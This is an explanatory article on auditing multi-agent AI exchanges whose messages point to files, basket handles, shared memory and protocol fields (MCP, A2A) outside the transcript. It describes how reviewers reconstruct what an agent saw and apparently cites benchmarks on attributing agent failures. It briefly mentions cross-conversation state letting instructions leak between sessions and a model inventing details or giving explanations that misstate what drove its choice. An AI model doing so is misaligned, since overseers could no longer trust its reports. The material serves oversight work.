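# Agent messages that depend on shared memory, tool outputs and identifiers outside the transcript

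## What a transcript contains and what its messages point to

AI agents that work together often send each other messages that point to content instead of containing it. A message might include a file path, a task number, the name of an entry in shared memory, or an identifier that a web service issued a minute earlier. The recipient can usually look up the content, but someone who reads the exchange a week later may find that the file has changed or that the service has deleted what the identifier referred to.

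The transcript is the record of messages between agents that a reviewer, either a person or a model, reads to understand or judge what the agents did. An outside reference is anything in a message, or in the fields that accompany it, whose meaning depends on content missing from the transcript. Its referent is the thing it points to. Resolving a reference means finding its referent as it was at the relevant moment. Opening a referenced file now may not be enough, because its contents may have changed since then.

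### Agents, tools and the harness

An agent is built on a language model, a program that takes text in and puts text out. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts open AI models, explains that the model alone answers one prompt, stops, and keeps no memory between calls. To read a file or search the web, the model writes a structured request, called a tool call. Software around the model runs the request and feeds the result back as text in the next call. When this cycle repeats without a person steering each step, the model and software together are an agent. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an engineering post from the company behind the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model.

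The harness is the software around the model. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) uses the word for all code that runs between model calls. This code parses and executes tool calls, assembles the next prompt, shortens the history when it grows too long, and reads and writes memory. Hugging Face uses the word more narrowly, separating the harness, which runs the loop, from the scaffolding, which supplies the instructions and tool descriptions. It acknowledges, however, that for products such as Claude Code, "harness" is used for everything except the model. The broad sense suits a reviewer better because the same code that builds the prompts also determines what goes into the logs. Many harnesses write a trace, a log of the run that is fuller than the transcript and may include model inputs, tool calls and results.

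A subagent is an agent that another agent calls to do part of a job. In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent plans the work and starts three to five subagents in parallel, each with its own separate context. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, a subagent's intermediate tool calls and results stay inside it and only its final message returns to the parent. A subagent might read dozens of files and return a short summary, so the lead agent doesn't have to read the files. A reviewer with only the messages can see the subagent's instruction and report, but not the work in between.

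### A message that is readable but not understandable

Suppose an office uses agents to buy its supplies. A coordinator, the agent that hands out the work, writes to a purchasing agent: "Order the items in /work/shortlist.csv, apply the exclusions we agreed, and use basket bsk_a1b2c3." A reviewer who has only this message can read every word but cannot tell what the purchasing agent ordered, which items it left out, or whose basket it filled.

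The office, the agents and the order are invented, but the basket's identifier comes from the specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. The specification uses it to show how a server can keep information from one call to the next. The agent calls a tool that creates a basket, and the server returns the string bsk_a1b2c3. This kind of identifier is called a handle. The server stores the basket's contents, and the model keeps only the handle and passes it back in each later call.

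Handles became the protocol's recommended method in July 2026, when a new version dropped the sessions that had let servers silently tie a basket to a connection. The Model Context Protocol maintainers argued in their announcement that explicit handles work better than hidden session state because the model can see a handle and pass it from one tool to another. According to the proposal behind the change, the software coordinating several agents can then share a basket among them or keep it separate. Passing a basket from a coordinator to a purchasing agent is therefore an ordinary use of the design.

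The handle identifies the basket, though it doesn't show whose basket it was. Where callers have to log in, the specification treats a handle as "a name, not a capability", meaning that the server should check on every call whether this caller may use this basket. The evidence about ownership and permission is on the server.

A message is readable when a reviewer can make sense of its words, and understandable when the reviewer can also tell what is being requested. The difference is even clearer in an example from Madabhushi (2026), *MCP sessions are gone. Where should your state live?*, in which a shop server's checkout tool takes no arguments. A person asked to approve the call sees an irreversible purchase and no indication of which cart it concerns. Making the cart's identifier a required argument exposes the dependency, and returning a label such as "Office supplies" with the identifier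 gives the person something to judge. The coordinator's message falls between these two versions because it has an identifier but no label. Its phrase about "the exclusions we agreed" has neither, which is easy to miss because the phrase looks like ordinary English.

### Four places where state lives

To find what a message points to, a reviewer has to know where agents store information. A system's state is the information it holds at a given moment and needs to continue. Lin (2025), in *Architecting efficient context-aware multi-agent framework for production*, describes the four places that hold state in Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), an open-source framework for building agents.

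The working context is everything the harness gives the model for a single call: instructions, selected history, tool results, recalled memories, and references to stored files. ADK builds a new one for each call and then discards it. Unless the harness logged the context the purchasing agent had when it placed the order, a reviewer has to reconstruct it from the other three places.

In ADK, the session is the lasting log of an interaction, with every user message, agent reply, tool call, tool result and error recorded as a separate event. ADK selects and reformats these events to produce the history portion of the working context, so a given model call may leave out some events in the session. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that also keeps the session as an append-only log outside the model's context.

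Sessions are not always complete either. Long runs need compaction, which replaces older material with a shorter summary. ADK can write that summary into the session as a new event, and the system may then discard the original events. Anthropic notes that, with compaction in general, the original messages can be recovered only if they have been stored.

In Lin's scheme, memory is searchable knowledge that outlives a session, such as a user's preferences or past decisions. A shared memory is a store that several agents can read and write, and the coordinator and the purchasing agent keep their agreed exclusions in one. Content gets from memory into the working context in two ways. An agent may notice a gap and call a search tool, or the system may run a similarity search on the latest user input and insert the results before the model starts. In the second case, there is no request from the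 agent for a reviewer to find.

Artifacts are files and other data objects that agents refer to by name and version instead of pasting them into the prompt. According to ADK's *Artifacts* documentation, saving a file under an existing name creates a new version, and loading it without a version number returns the latest one. A plain filename belongs to one session, while the prefix "user:" makes the file available across all of a user's sessions. So "summary.txt" in Monday's session is a different object from "summary.txt" in Tuesday's. The path /work/shortlist.csv is similarly ambiguous because it gives the file's location but not which state of the file the coordinator meant.

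The basket fits none of Lin's four stores, because the shop's server keeps it, not the agent framework. Shah and Kathrotia also list the working context, the session history and persistent memory, but their fourth store is the environment, meaning whatever the agent acts on, such as files, running processes, web pages and browser sessions. Lin's list covers what a framework stores for the agents, but a reviewer needs the environment too. Shah and Kathrotia say many failures happen when information moves between stores, for instance when a summary added to the context leaves out a user's constraint. They argue that ordinary traces, which log prompts and tool calls, do not record what moves between stores.

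### Why builders send references instead of content

The coordinator could have pasted the shortlist and the exclusions into its message, which would have left the reviewer far less to look for. Builders have good reasons not to have agents do this routinely.

One is cost, since models read and write text in tokens, short chunks that are usually the unit of billing. *What Should Agents Say?* (2026) traces the token cost of multi-agent work to repetition: one agent's output becomes part of another's input, and later agents have to process it again. Anthropic reported in its 2025 post that single agents typically used about four times as many tokens as chat, and multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many. Lin gives the example of a five-megabyte spreadsheet in a chat history, which every later turn then includes.

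A transcript's length is also limited by the model's context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at one call. Lin observes that real workloads eventually overflow even the largest window. Performance tends to decline before that point. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", a decline in how accurately models recall information as the number of tokens grows. It attributes the decline partly to the architecture, in which every token can attend to every other, so *n* tokens form *n*² pairwise relationships and attention is spread more thinly. Training adds to the problem because short sequences are more common than long ones in the training data.

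*The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes this problem in a session where four subagents were reworking part of a codebase. The orchestrator, Garg's name for the coordinating agent, twice checked on their progress with a tool that returned a subagent's entire raw transcript, which ran to tens of thousands of tokens. The text stayed in the orchestrator's context for every later turn, whether or not it was useful. Garg suspects this was the session's largest cost but treats that as a hypothesis because he had no per-call token accounting. Since this is one engineer's session, it is weak evidence of the burden's size, though good evidence of how it arises. In a later revision, he had the orchestrator direct subagents to the relevant instruction file instead of pasting its text, again replacing content with a reference.

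The last reason is that retelling can lose detail. Anthropic's 2025 post recommends that subagents store their work in an external system and pass "lightweight references" back to the coordinator, to limit the "game of telephone". Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured such losses in 56 small game-like worlds with hidden rules. Either a single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history, or eight agents played one round each and left their successors notes of at most 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain of eight agents, which lost between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its full history.

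For the stronger models, most of that loss came from writing summaries of summaries. Liu let each writer consult the full record of earlier lives while keeping the 300-character limit. This recovered 70% and 82% of the loss for the two strongest models on the worlds with the largest losses. For a weaker model it recovered 40%. The worlds are synthetic, and Liu does not claim that the percentages carry over to real work. His advice is to store the full history separately from the working context, so that each agent can consult it before summarizing. The agents then need some way of pointing to that history.

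Retelling does not always lose information, however. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, had models pass on briefs of twelve facts through six retellings, with instructions to preserve everything. A strong model kept at least 97.3% of the facts in each of five message formats, while a small model with 1.5 billion parameters kept between 61% and 82%, depending on the format. The risk therefore comes from weak models and from condensing, which is much of what subagents are used for. Anthropic says a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand. It is therefore better to put a long research report in a file. The case for using a file is much weaker for a handful of exclusions, which a capable coordinator could have written out with little effort and little risk of error.

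Google's version of the practice is what Lin calls the handle pattern. Large data stays in the artifact store, and by default the agent receives only a name and a summary. When the agent needs the data, it calls a tool that loads the content into the working context, and by default the content is removed once the call or task is complete. Anthropic describes much the same method with file paths, stored queries and web links, and points out that names and folders are themselves informative. A reviewer can guess from the name shortlist.csv that the file holds a list of candidates for purchase, but not which products were on it.

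A reviewer also should not assume that the recipient had more information than the transcript contains. ADK lets one agent hand work to another with either the full history or only a fresh prompt. If the purchasing agent started without the history, "the exclusions we agreed" may have been as unclear to it as to the reviewer, unless it looked them up in shared memory.

### What a reviewer needs, and when it has to exist

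Banning references would be a poor remedy, because they save money, keep the working context from filling up, and avoid the loss of detail that comes with retelling long documents. The remaining questions are what a reviewer must reconstruct to understand or judge an exchange, and which design choices keep that reconstruction possible.

Much of the evidence an audit needs has to exist before anyone asks for it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory and state in agents, finds little work on auditing and gives a structural reason why it is difficult. An audit depends on provenance, a record of where each piece of information came from, and the system has to write that record while it runs. Without it, an auditor can inspect only the current state, not what a past action was based on. For example, an auditor can open /work/shortlist.csv and read today's list, but can't tell whether the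 purchasing agent ordered from the same one.

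## Finding every outside reference in an exchange

A reviewer has to notice a reference before working out what it points to, so the first task is to list every outside reference in the exchange, one per row. Each row has the words or field that make the reference, the message it came in, and a blank for the referent. The blanks can be left until the list is complete, because a reviewer who opens each file as soon as it is mentioned may never reach the vague phrase at the end of the message that determined what happened.

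Outside references come in four kinds. The first is identifiers in the text, including paths, web addresses, artifact names and handles. The second is descriptions, such as "the exclusions we agreed", that refer to something without naming it. The third is fields sent alongside the text, which hold values that software reads but people seldom see. The fourth is silent dependence, where an agent relied on outside content that no message mentions, for instance because the harness ran a similarity search and added some memories. Each kind needs a different search, so the reviewer goes through the exchange once for each. The reviewer starts from the raw messages because a chat-style viewer may show only their text.

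### Identifiers and descriptions in the text

Software can find most identifiers. A short script can search for slashes, file extensions, the "://" of a web address, and runs of letters and digits that no dictionary contains. It would catch both /work/shortlist.csv and bsk_a1b2c3, but it would miss identifiers that look like ordinary text. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed sessions from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), lists several official servers whose tools already pass identifiers from call to call. GitHub's, for example, returns a pull request number, which identifies a proposed code change. That number is a bare integer, so the script would miss the reference in "merge 412 when the tests pass". The reviewer has to learn what numbering the agents' tools use and search for that as well.

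To interpret an identifier, a reader also needs to know which server issued it. For example, bsk_a1b2c3 refers to a basket on one shop's server, but the coordinator's message doesn't name that server. The tool's name isn't enough to identify the server either, since tool names are unique only within a server, and two servers may even have the same name, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* page. The inventory should therefore record which server the agent called, by its address if the log has one.

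A pattern search can't find a reference made by description, because it consists of ordinary words. Such references can be recognized because they depend on shared knowledge. "The usual supplier", "same as last time" and "the latest version" all require the recipient to know which one is meant, so the reviewer should look for the passage in the transcript that identifies it. MuleSoft's *Using A2A Protocol in Agent Networks*, documentation from a company that sells integration software, includes a typical case: "Reuse the itinerary from my earlier booking." The sentence contains no file name or number, but nobody could act on it without seeing another conversation.

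People miss descriptions like "the exclusions" because such phrases read smoothly. A model reviewing the exchange can also miss one by making a sensible guess (the exclusions are probably the items over budget) and reasoning from it, and that mistake is harder to spot. It helps to make the reviewer quote the passage that shows what each phrase refers to. If there is no such passage, the phrase goes on the list.

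### Fields sent beside the text

The readable text is only part of what one program sends to another. In an example from the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of its new version, a server pauses mid-call to ask the user "Delete 3 files?" The server also sends a field named requestState, which the client returns with the answer so that any copy of the server can continue the work. The field's value is written in base64, a common way of representing data in letters and digits, and it decodes to a step number and three file names (a, b and c). The user who approves the deletion sees only the number of files, as does a reviewer who reads only the question, although the names were in the same payload. Another server might encrypt the string, in which case the reviewer could record only that it exists.

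A reviewer can find outside references mechanically by printing each message in full, listing every field that has a value, including nested fields, and checking whether each value names something stored elsewhere. This fails if the exported transcript contains only the text of the messages.

### Agent2Agent, field by field

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard for exchanges between agents that different companies may have built with different software. The agent that makes a request is the client, and the agent that receives it is the server. The server can answer directly or open a task, which is a unit of work with an ID, status, history and output. Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a reference for A2A's data formats, lists eight fields in a message. The messageId field identifies the message, and role shows whether the client or the server sent it. The other six fields (contextId, taskId,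 referenceTaskIds, parts, metadata and extensions) can each refer to something outside the transcript.

The contextId groups messages and tasks that belong to one conversation but has no content of its own. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows the server to store internal state, conversation history or model context under that ID and to decide when to delete it. A client may also leave out the contextId and send only the taskId of an existing task, from which the server infers the context. A message without a contextId can therefore still depend on earlier context.

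In an example from MuleSoft, a user tells its broker agent that their favorite fruit is dragonfruit and their order number is ORD-4521. In the next request, which has the same contextId, the user asks, "What is my favorite fruit and my order number?" The broker answers correctly because it started the new task with the earlier conversation already loaded. A reviewer whose transcript begins with the second request sees the correct answer but not where the broker got it.

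A contextId doesn't always load earlier messages, though. MuleSoft's memory holds roughly the latest 200 messages, leaves out tool calls and their results, and expires after 24 hours by default. It also depends on the caller's login. If an administrator applies two access policies in the wrong order, the broker can't identify the caller and loads no history, and the caller gets no error. The inventory should describe a contextId as a possible dependence on earlier conversation until a log shows whether the broker loaded any history.

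The ID can also change at every handoff. When one MuleSoft broker hands work to another, the second broker issues its own contextId and taskId. The first broker keeps a mapping between the two pairs of IDs, but the original client never sees the new pair. A reviewer who has only the client's messages needs that mapping to find the rest of the exchange. The same ID can also have a different name in other software. In LangChain's server documentation, the contextId corresponds to a thread_id in LangGraph, LangChain's agent framework, so thread_id is the term to search for in LangGraph's records.

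The referenceTaskIds field lists other tasks that the server should consult. In A2A Protocol's *Life of a Task*, a client asks for a picture of a sailboat and then writes, "Please modify the sailboat to be red", with the first task's ID in this field. The text alone doesn't identify which sailboat, but the ID narrows it to one task, and it keeps referring to the same work because a finished task can't restart. A task can have several outputs, though, so the server has to infer which one the client wants changed, or ask. A careful client identifies the output by putting an artifactId and a taskId in the metadata, which is one reason to read the metadata. The taskId is needed because an artifactId has to be unique only within its task.

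A file name may not identify a single version of an artifact. The red sailboat gets a new artifactId but keeps the name sailboat_image.png, so a later message about "sailboat_image.png" could refer to either picture. The protocol has no field linking one version to the next, so the client has to keep track of versions.

The message's content is in its parts, each of which is text, raw, url or data. A file sent as raw is included in the message as base64, so the transcript contains it if the export kept the bytes. A file sent as url is an outside reference, because the message has only its address and the content there can change. Data parts and metadata can both hold any structured values, so identifiers may be nested several levels deep in either. Each entry under extensions is the address of an add-on to the protocol, and the reviewer may need the add-on's definition to understand some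 of the metadata.

A script that searches for files has to match the version of A2A used in the log. Earlier versions labeled each part with a field called `kind`, which was set to "file" for files. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that version 1.0 dropped this label and that software now has to tell objects apart by which field is present. A script that looks for the old label will find no files in a version 1.0 log, so an exchange with attachments will appear to have none.

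Even a full list of fields covers only what the client pointed to, not what the server used. Under the A2A Protocol's principle of opaque execution, agents cooperate using the abilities they advertise and the messages they exchange, and need not reveal their reasoning, their plans or how their tools work. The specification's goals extend this to internal state and memory. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's summary, the client gets a card describing the agent, a task ID and the states the task passes through. A server may disclose more, but a reviewer on the client's side can't count on it. The inventory therefore needs a row for the remote agent's memory and tools, even if the only entry is "unknown".

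### Resources and links in the Model Context Protocol

In MCP, a resource is data that a server offers for reading, and each resource has a URI, an address in the same general form as a web address. Model Context Protocol's *Resources* (2026, version dated July 28) allows the address to begin with https://, file://, git:// or a prefix the developer invents. A search for "://" will catch most of the invented prefixes. A file:// resource need not correspond to a file on any disk, so a reviewer who finds nothing at that path has not shown that the resource never existed.

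A tool can return a resource embedded in the result, with its text or bytes, or as a link with only a URI, a name, and perhaps a description. If a log has been shortened to "the tool returned main.rs", readers can't tell whether the original result included the file's content. In the raw result, the type field is "resource" for embedded content and "resource_link" for a link.

A reviewer can't build the inventory by asking the server for its list of resources, because a tool may return links to resources that the list omits. The list can also vary with the caller's permissions, so a reviewer who logs in under another account may get a different list from the one the agent got. The entries have no version field, and the server doesn't have to include the time of the last change.

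MCP requests also have a _meta field for information about the request itself. It may contain a traceparent value, an ID that links the call to a trace covering several programs. This value is worth a row because it can lead a reviewer to a fuller log, even though it contains no information about the order or the basket.

### Dependence that no message mentions

When an agent silently depends on outside material, the messages contain no reference to search for. The recalled memories in Google's framework are one source of such material. MCP resources can be another, because the specification lets the application around the model choose which resources to include, and the application may do this automatically by its own rules. The agent then works from a document that nobody requested in the messages.

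If the harness logged the agent's working context, the reviewer can detect this directly by comparing that context with the transcript. Anything in the context that did not come from a message or from a reference already on the list gets a new row, though the row doesn't show that the agent read or used the material. Without that log, the reviewer can check how the harness was set up. If it loads memories before every call, every message to that agent gets a row for those memories, however the message is worded.

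The reviewer can also work backward from what the agent did. If the agent placed an order, for example, the reviewer can check where the products, quantities, price and address came from. If one of these details isn't in any message or in anything the listed references point to, the inventory is probably missing a reference, although the model may have invented the detail.

### How the shopping basket became visible

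Until July 2026, MCP's own sessions produced silent dependence. A server could open a session and send the client a session ID in the Mcp-Session-Id header, which is part of the web request, not the tool call. The client attached the ID to every later request, and the server used it to find the right basket. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) begins with the removal of the session and its header. With handles in their place, a purchase changes as follows.

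| Step | With a session | With a handle |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The server puts a session ID in a header | create_basket() returns "Created basket bsk_a1b2c3" |
| Add an item | add_item("shoes") | add_item("bsk_a1b2c3", "shoes") |
| Pay | checkout() | checkout("bsk_a1b2c3") |

In the session version, the tool calls are identical whichever basket they affect. In the handle version, two agents can fill the same basket only if one gives the other the basket_id, so the identifier appears in the coordinator's message and therefore in the transcript.

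The change helps reviewers, but the main argument for it was that sessions did not work for storing things. Nobody had defined how long a session lasted. Alexander reports that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call and that Claude.ai did the same until recently. Most desktop programs opened one at launch and kept it until they closed, web clients typically opened one for each page load, and almost no client resumed a session after a restart. A basket kept in a session could therefore disappear before the second item was added, or persist across every conversation in the same window. A shared basket is worse for a reviewer than a lost one, because someone reading one conversation's transcript would have had no reason to ask for the other's. The Agentic AI Foundation describes how two conversations could share state through one server, so that instructions in one influenced the other.

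A session also allowed only one of each resource, such as a basket or a browser. Alexander's example is a coordinator whose subagents research products on different websites for a single order. The subagents need a shared basket but separate browsers. Sharing a session makes them disrupt each other's browsing, while separate sessions split the order across several baskets. With handles, the coordinator creates one basket and gives its ID to every subagent, and each subagent opens its own browser.

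To estimate how much the removal would break, Alexander used a language model to classify 1,000 randomly sampled repositories of open-source MCP servers. In 90.0%, the application did not refer to the session ID. Another 6.3% had only routing or setup code for it, 2.5% kept application state under it, and 1.2% used it in gateways or to tie login data to a session.

This is good evidence that few developers relied on sessions, but weaker evidence that hidden state was rare. The sample counts repositories rather than use, so a heavily used server counts as much as an abandoned experiment, and Alexander gives no error rate for the model's classifications. The larger problem is that the survey looked for sessions, and servers can keep state without them. Alexander says the most common servers with state run as a process on the user's machine and keep the state in that process for as long as it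 runs. They never had a session ID, so they would fall among the 90%.

Those local servers can keep working as before under the new version, though the proposal urges their developers to adopt handles. Session-based servers also still exist. Vaswani (2026), in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*, describes how to run an old server beside a new one for clients that still need sessions. Alexander's migration advice includes another option, storing state under the caller's login. A basket stored that way needs no ID in the call and, like a basket stored in a session, is invisible in a transcript.

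The reviewer can start by checking the protocol version, which every request must now include. In any version, a stronger sign of hidden state is a tool that acts on something without an argument to identify it. For example, a checkout call with no basket_id must get its basket from somewhere other than its arguments.

### Handles that software cannot recognize

A person who sees basket_id among the arguments can tell that the call depends on a basket. Software can't reliably tell, because MCP has no data type or label for handles. In the add_item call, the basket's ID and the product code are both plain strings. Only the argument names and tool descriptions suggest that the ID refers to a basket an agent created a few minutes earlier.

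Alexander acknowledges this gap and leaves it to a later proposal, which might label the result field as a handle or have the tool that creates a basket share a definition with the tools that use it. Before compaction or a handover to another agent, software could then list the handles still in use. This matters because a handle lost in compaction leaves its basket stranded on the server.

For now, a reviewer who has the tool calls can approximate the list by collecting every string that first appears in a tool result and later appears as an argument. This finds bsk_a1b2c3 even if the reviewer knows nothing about baskets. It also picks up ordinary data, such as a city name copied from a search result, so someone has to sort the output. It misses any handle that the agent received before the log begins. An argument name ending in "_id" is a useful clue, but developers can name arguments however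 they like. The handles offer few clues, since Alexander advises developers to make them opaque so that models don't try to guess them.

Asking the server instead is not dependable, because a tool that lists a caller's baskets is optional. Servers can also issue handles for long-running tasks, but the new version removed the method for listing those tasks because, without sessions, there was no safe way to limit whose tasks it returned.

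File references may get a marker before other references do. In November 2026, the Model Context Protocol maintainers published a draft extension under which a tool's definition marks a file argument with the label x-mcp-file. The tool can also require a SHA-256 digest, a fingerprint computed from the file's content. A script could then find these arguments without guessing. But the extension is optional, it had no reference implementation when the maintainers announced it, and it wouldn't mark references to baskets or browsers. The client's software, rather than the model, also fills in the argument, so a reviewer would need the tool call itself to find the file's ID.

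### The purchasing message, reference by reference

The coordinator wrote, "Order the items in /work/shortlist.csv, apply the exclusions we agreed, and use basket bsk_a1b2c3." Suppose it sent this over A2A, and the raw message also contains the contextId ctx-supplies-12 and, in referenceTaskIds, task-quotes-31, the ID of a task in which a research agent collected prices. Suppose also that the purchasing agent's order had a delivery address that appears in no message. The inventory then looks like this.

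| Kind | Reference | What the message leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier in the text | /work/shortlist.csv | Which state of the file the coordinator meant |
| Identifier in the text | bsk_a1b2c3 | Which server issued it, whose basket it is, and what was already in it |
| Description in words | "the items" | Whether this means every row, and in what quantities |
| Description in words | "the exclusions we agreed" | What they were, and which agents "we" includes |
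| Field beside the text | contextId: ctx-supplies-12 | Which earlier messages the purchasing agent received with this one, if any |
| Field beside the text | referenceTaskIds: task-quotes-31 | Which of that task's outputs the coordinator had in mind |
| Silent dependence | Delivery address | Where the purchasing agent got it |
| Silent dependence | Login at the shop | Which account the order used, and what that account allowed |

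A pattern search would have found the first two rows, and a printout of the raw message would have shown the two fields. Finding the descriptions required a reader to stop at "the items" and "we agreed" and ask what each referred to. The login is on the list because an order needs an account and the message doesn't specify one.

The delivery address is in the table only because the order contained it. It might have come from a note that the harness added from shared memory or from a default in the shop's account, or the model might have made it up, and there is no way to tell which from the messages. If a remembered note had instead led the agent to leave out a product, nothing in the order would have looked odd, and the table would have had one fewer row.

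## Deciding how much outside context a reviewer needs

The inventory for the coordinator's message has eight rows, and filling in every blank could take more work than an order of office supplies justifies. For some rows the reviewer only needs to know that the referent existed, while for others they need the exact words the purchasing agent received. It helps to separate the questions a reviewer can ask about a referent before deciding how many referents to trace.

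### Four questions about a referent

Suppose the exclusions are listed in a shared memory note that reads "No refurbished toner, and nothing from Halden Supplies." A reviewer can ask whether the note existed when the agent placed the order, whether the agent could access it, whether its text entered the agent's working context, and whether it affected the decision.

| Question | What can answer it | A possible answer for the exclusions |
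|---|---|---|
| Did it exist? | The store's history of writes and deletions | The coordinator saved the note at 9:10, and nobody had deleted it by the time of the order |
| Could the agent reach it? | The permissions and tools that the agent and its harness had at the time | The agent had a memory search tool, and its login covered the coordinator's notes |
| Did it enter the working context? | The logged input of the model call that produced the order | The note's text is in the input |
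| Did it affect the decision? | Inference from what the agent did, or a re-run with the note changed | Without the note, the agent buys the refurbished toner |

If the logs were kept, a reviewer can use them to answer the first three questions but not the fourth. A model's input may run to thousands of words, and a log of the input and output doesn't show which words affected the output. If the agent explained its choice, the explanation is some evidence, but a model can cite a note that had no effect or leave out one that did.

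A reviewer can easily treat a yes to one question as a yes to the next, for example by concluding that an agent knew about a file because it was in the folder. The reviewer can also wrongly conclude that a note had no effect on the order because the purchasing agent never received it. The coordinator may have read the note and taken the toner off the shortlist before sending its message. The reviewer should therefore ask the questions separately for each agent.

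The answer to the third question can also be partial, so the reviewer should record how much of the referent the model received. Google's ADK by default gives an agent only an artifact's name and summary, so finding "shortlist.csv" in the model's input doesn't show that the rows were there. Some tool results never reach the context, because a program the agent wrote uses them and passes on only its own output.

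### Why the stored session is not what the model saw

A reviewer who asks for "the full log" will often get the stored session, which in ADK can differ a good deal from what the model received. According to Lin, ADK's contents processor selects session events for each working context and drops any that are irrelevant, incomplete or useful only to the framework. The session can therefore contain messages that never reached the model.

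Compaction widens the gap. ADK starts it when a session passes a set threshold, such as a number of invocations, and runs it asynchronously. Two calls a minute apart might therefore have had different versions of the same history, one containing the original discussion of the exclusions and the other only a sentence about it. ADK also offers filtering, in which plugins drop or trim material by fixed rules before it reaches the model.

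Subagents may get even less context. When one agent transfers control to another, a setting named include_contents determines whether the new agent gets the earlier history or only a fresh prompt. The default, which includes the history, passes on the caller's working context rather than the full session, so it leaves out anything already removed by selection or compaction. An agent called as a tool by another agent gets its instructions and the artifacts it needs, but no history. To know which case applies, the reviewer needs the agents' configuration from the day of the order.

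A transfer can also change how a message reads. Models work with a fixed set of roles, in which "assistant" means the model itself, and they have no role for another assistant. If the purchasing agent received the coordinator's past messages under the "assistant" role, it might conclude that it had done the coordinator's work. ADK can prevent this by recasting those messages as narrative, with a tag that marks them as background and names the agent that wrote them. It also marks or summarizes the other agent's tool calls. A reviewer might therefore find a complete tool result and a first-person promise from the coordinator ("I'll keep refurbished toner off the order") in the session, while the purchasing agent received a summary of the result and a report that the coordinator had said something about toner.

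The best evidence of what the model received is a log of the input itself. Without one, a reviewer can try to rebuild the input by running the same processors over the stored session. ADK makes this easier than most designs would because its processors have names and run in a set order. The result is still an estimate, because a memory search may now return different notes and compaction may have removed events that the original call used.

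### What missing inputs cost a reviewer

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse a review becomes without the inputs. They built TraceElephant, a collection of failed agent runs, and tested whether a model could find where each run went wrong. They recorded the runs by passing every language model request through a program that logged it and the response, without changing the agents' code.

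The runs came from three systems. Captain-Agent assembles a new team of agents for each task, and Magentic-One has an orchestrator that directs a fixed team. SWE-Agent is a single agent for software work, but the researchers treated its planning and tool-using components as separate units. Captain-Agent and Magentic-One worked on questions that require web research and tool use, and SWE-Agent worked on repairs to real software. Of the 380 runs, 220 failed: 85 by Captain-Agent, 91 by Magentic-One and 44 by SWE-Agent.

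Three people experienced in debugging such systems marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, which Chen and colleagues define as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. This need not be the first mistake. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent is supposed to check facts, the run can still recover until the checker misses the error, so that miss is the decisive step. Before any discussion, the annotators' agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They then settled the uncertain cases together. Even people who have the whole record evidently find it hard to pick out a single decisive step.

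Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the record. The table gives the results for their main method, an agent that could view every step's output and open any step's input. "Metadata" here means the task instruction, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's design and code.

| What the method could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Everything except metadata | 57% | 23% |
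| Everything except inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Chen and colleagues report that full traces improve accuracy by up to 76%. This is the relative gain for finding the step, where accuracy rose from 17% to 30%, or 13 percentage points. For finding the agent, the relative gain was 22%, or 12 points. They conclude that finding the step is more sensitive to missing information than finding the agent, but the two losses are nearly the same in percentage points. Even with full traces, the method named the wrong step in seven cases out of ten.

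These scores also depended on giving the method the correct answer to each task, or the test results for the software repairs. Reviewers may not have this information, and someone reviewing a purchase seldom does. Without it, the method found the right agent in 59% of cases and the right step in 26%.

The judging model was GPT-4o, from 2024, and the newer models in the comparison, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also old by now. Current models would probably score higher on every row of the table. It is harder to predict whether the gap between the rows would shrink, because a stronger model can use a full record better but can also guess better from a partial one.

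Who&When, an earlier benchmark of 184 failures, contains the agents' outputs but not their inputs. Chen and colleagues reviewed it and judged that in at least 21% of the cases a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from those outputs. The figure rests on their own reading of the cases, but a more capable reader would still lack the inputs.

Suppose the agent in the purchasing example bought refurbished toner. The outputs would contain the coordinator's message and then the order, whether the agent ignored the exclusions or never received them. If the agent ignored them, it is at fault. If it never received them, the fault probably lies with the coordinator or the harness. Even a record that includes the agents' visible reasoning may not show which happened, because the reasoning is also an output.

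### Testing whether the content made a difference

If instead the note was in the input and the agent left out the toner, the reviewer still doesn't know that the note was the reason. Chen and colleagues tested a method that can be adapted to this question. Their method picks up to three candidate steps from the written record and predicts what each would have produced without the mistake. It then replays the run, changes the input at the candidate step, and checks whether the next three steps match the prediction and whether the old failure returns. They chose a three-step window because a shorter one often showed no change in behavior, while a longer one let in random variation from tools and later decisions.

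Re-running raised accuracy at identifying the step from 30.3% to 33.3%, about seven more cases out of 220, and at identifying the agent from 65.9% to 66.7%. The gains may be small partly because the re-run only tests candidates from the first reading, so it can't correct a case in which that reading missed the real step. The method also checks only whether a step was responsible for what happened just after it, not whether fixing that step would have made the run succeed.

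For a single referent the test can be simpler, because the reviewer already knows what to change. They take the logged input of the call that produced the order and run it many times with the note and many times without it, since a model can give different outputs for the same input. If the agent leaves out the toner in 19 of 20 runs with the note and in 2 of 20 without it, the note very probably caused the omission. The reviewer should use recorded or simulated tool results, since a live checkout would buy the supplies again. If the original model is no longer available, the test shows how its replacement behaves.

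A result of "no difference" needs more care, because the shortlist might also have had a column marking the toner as excluded. Deleting the note would then change nothing, even though the note would have been enough without the column. In that case, the reviewer has to remove both the note and the column, then restore them one at a time.

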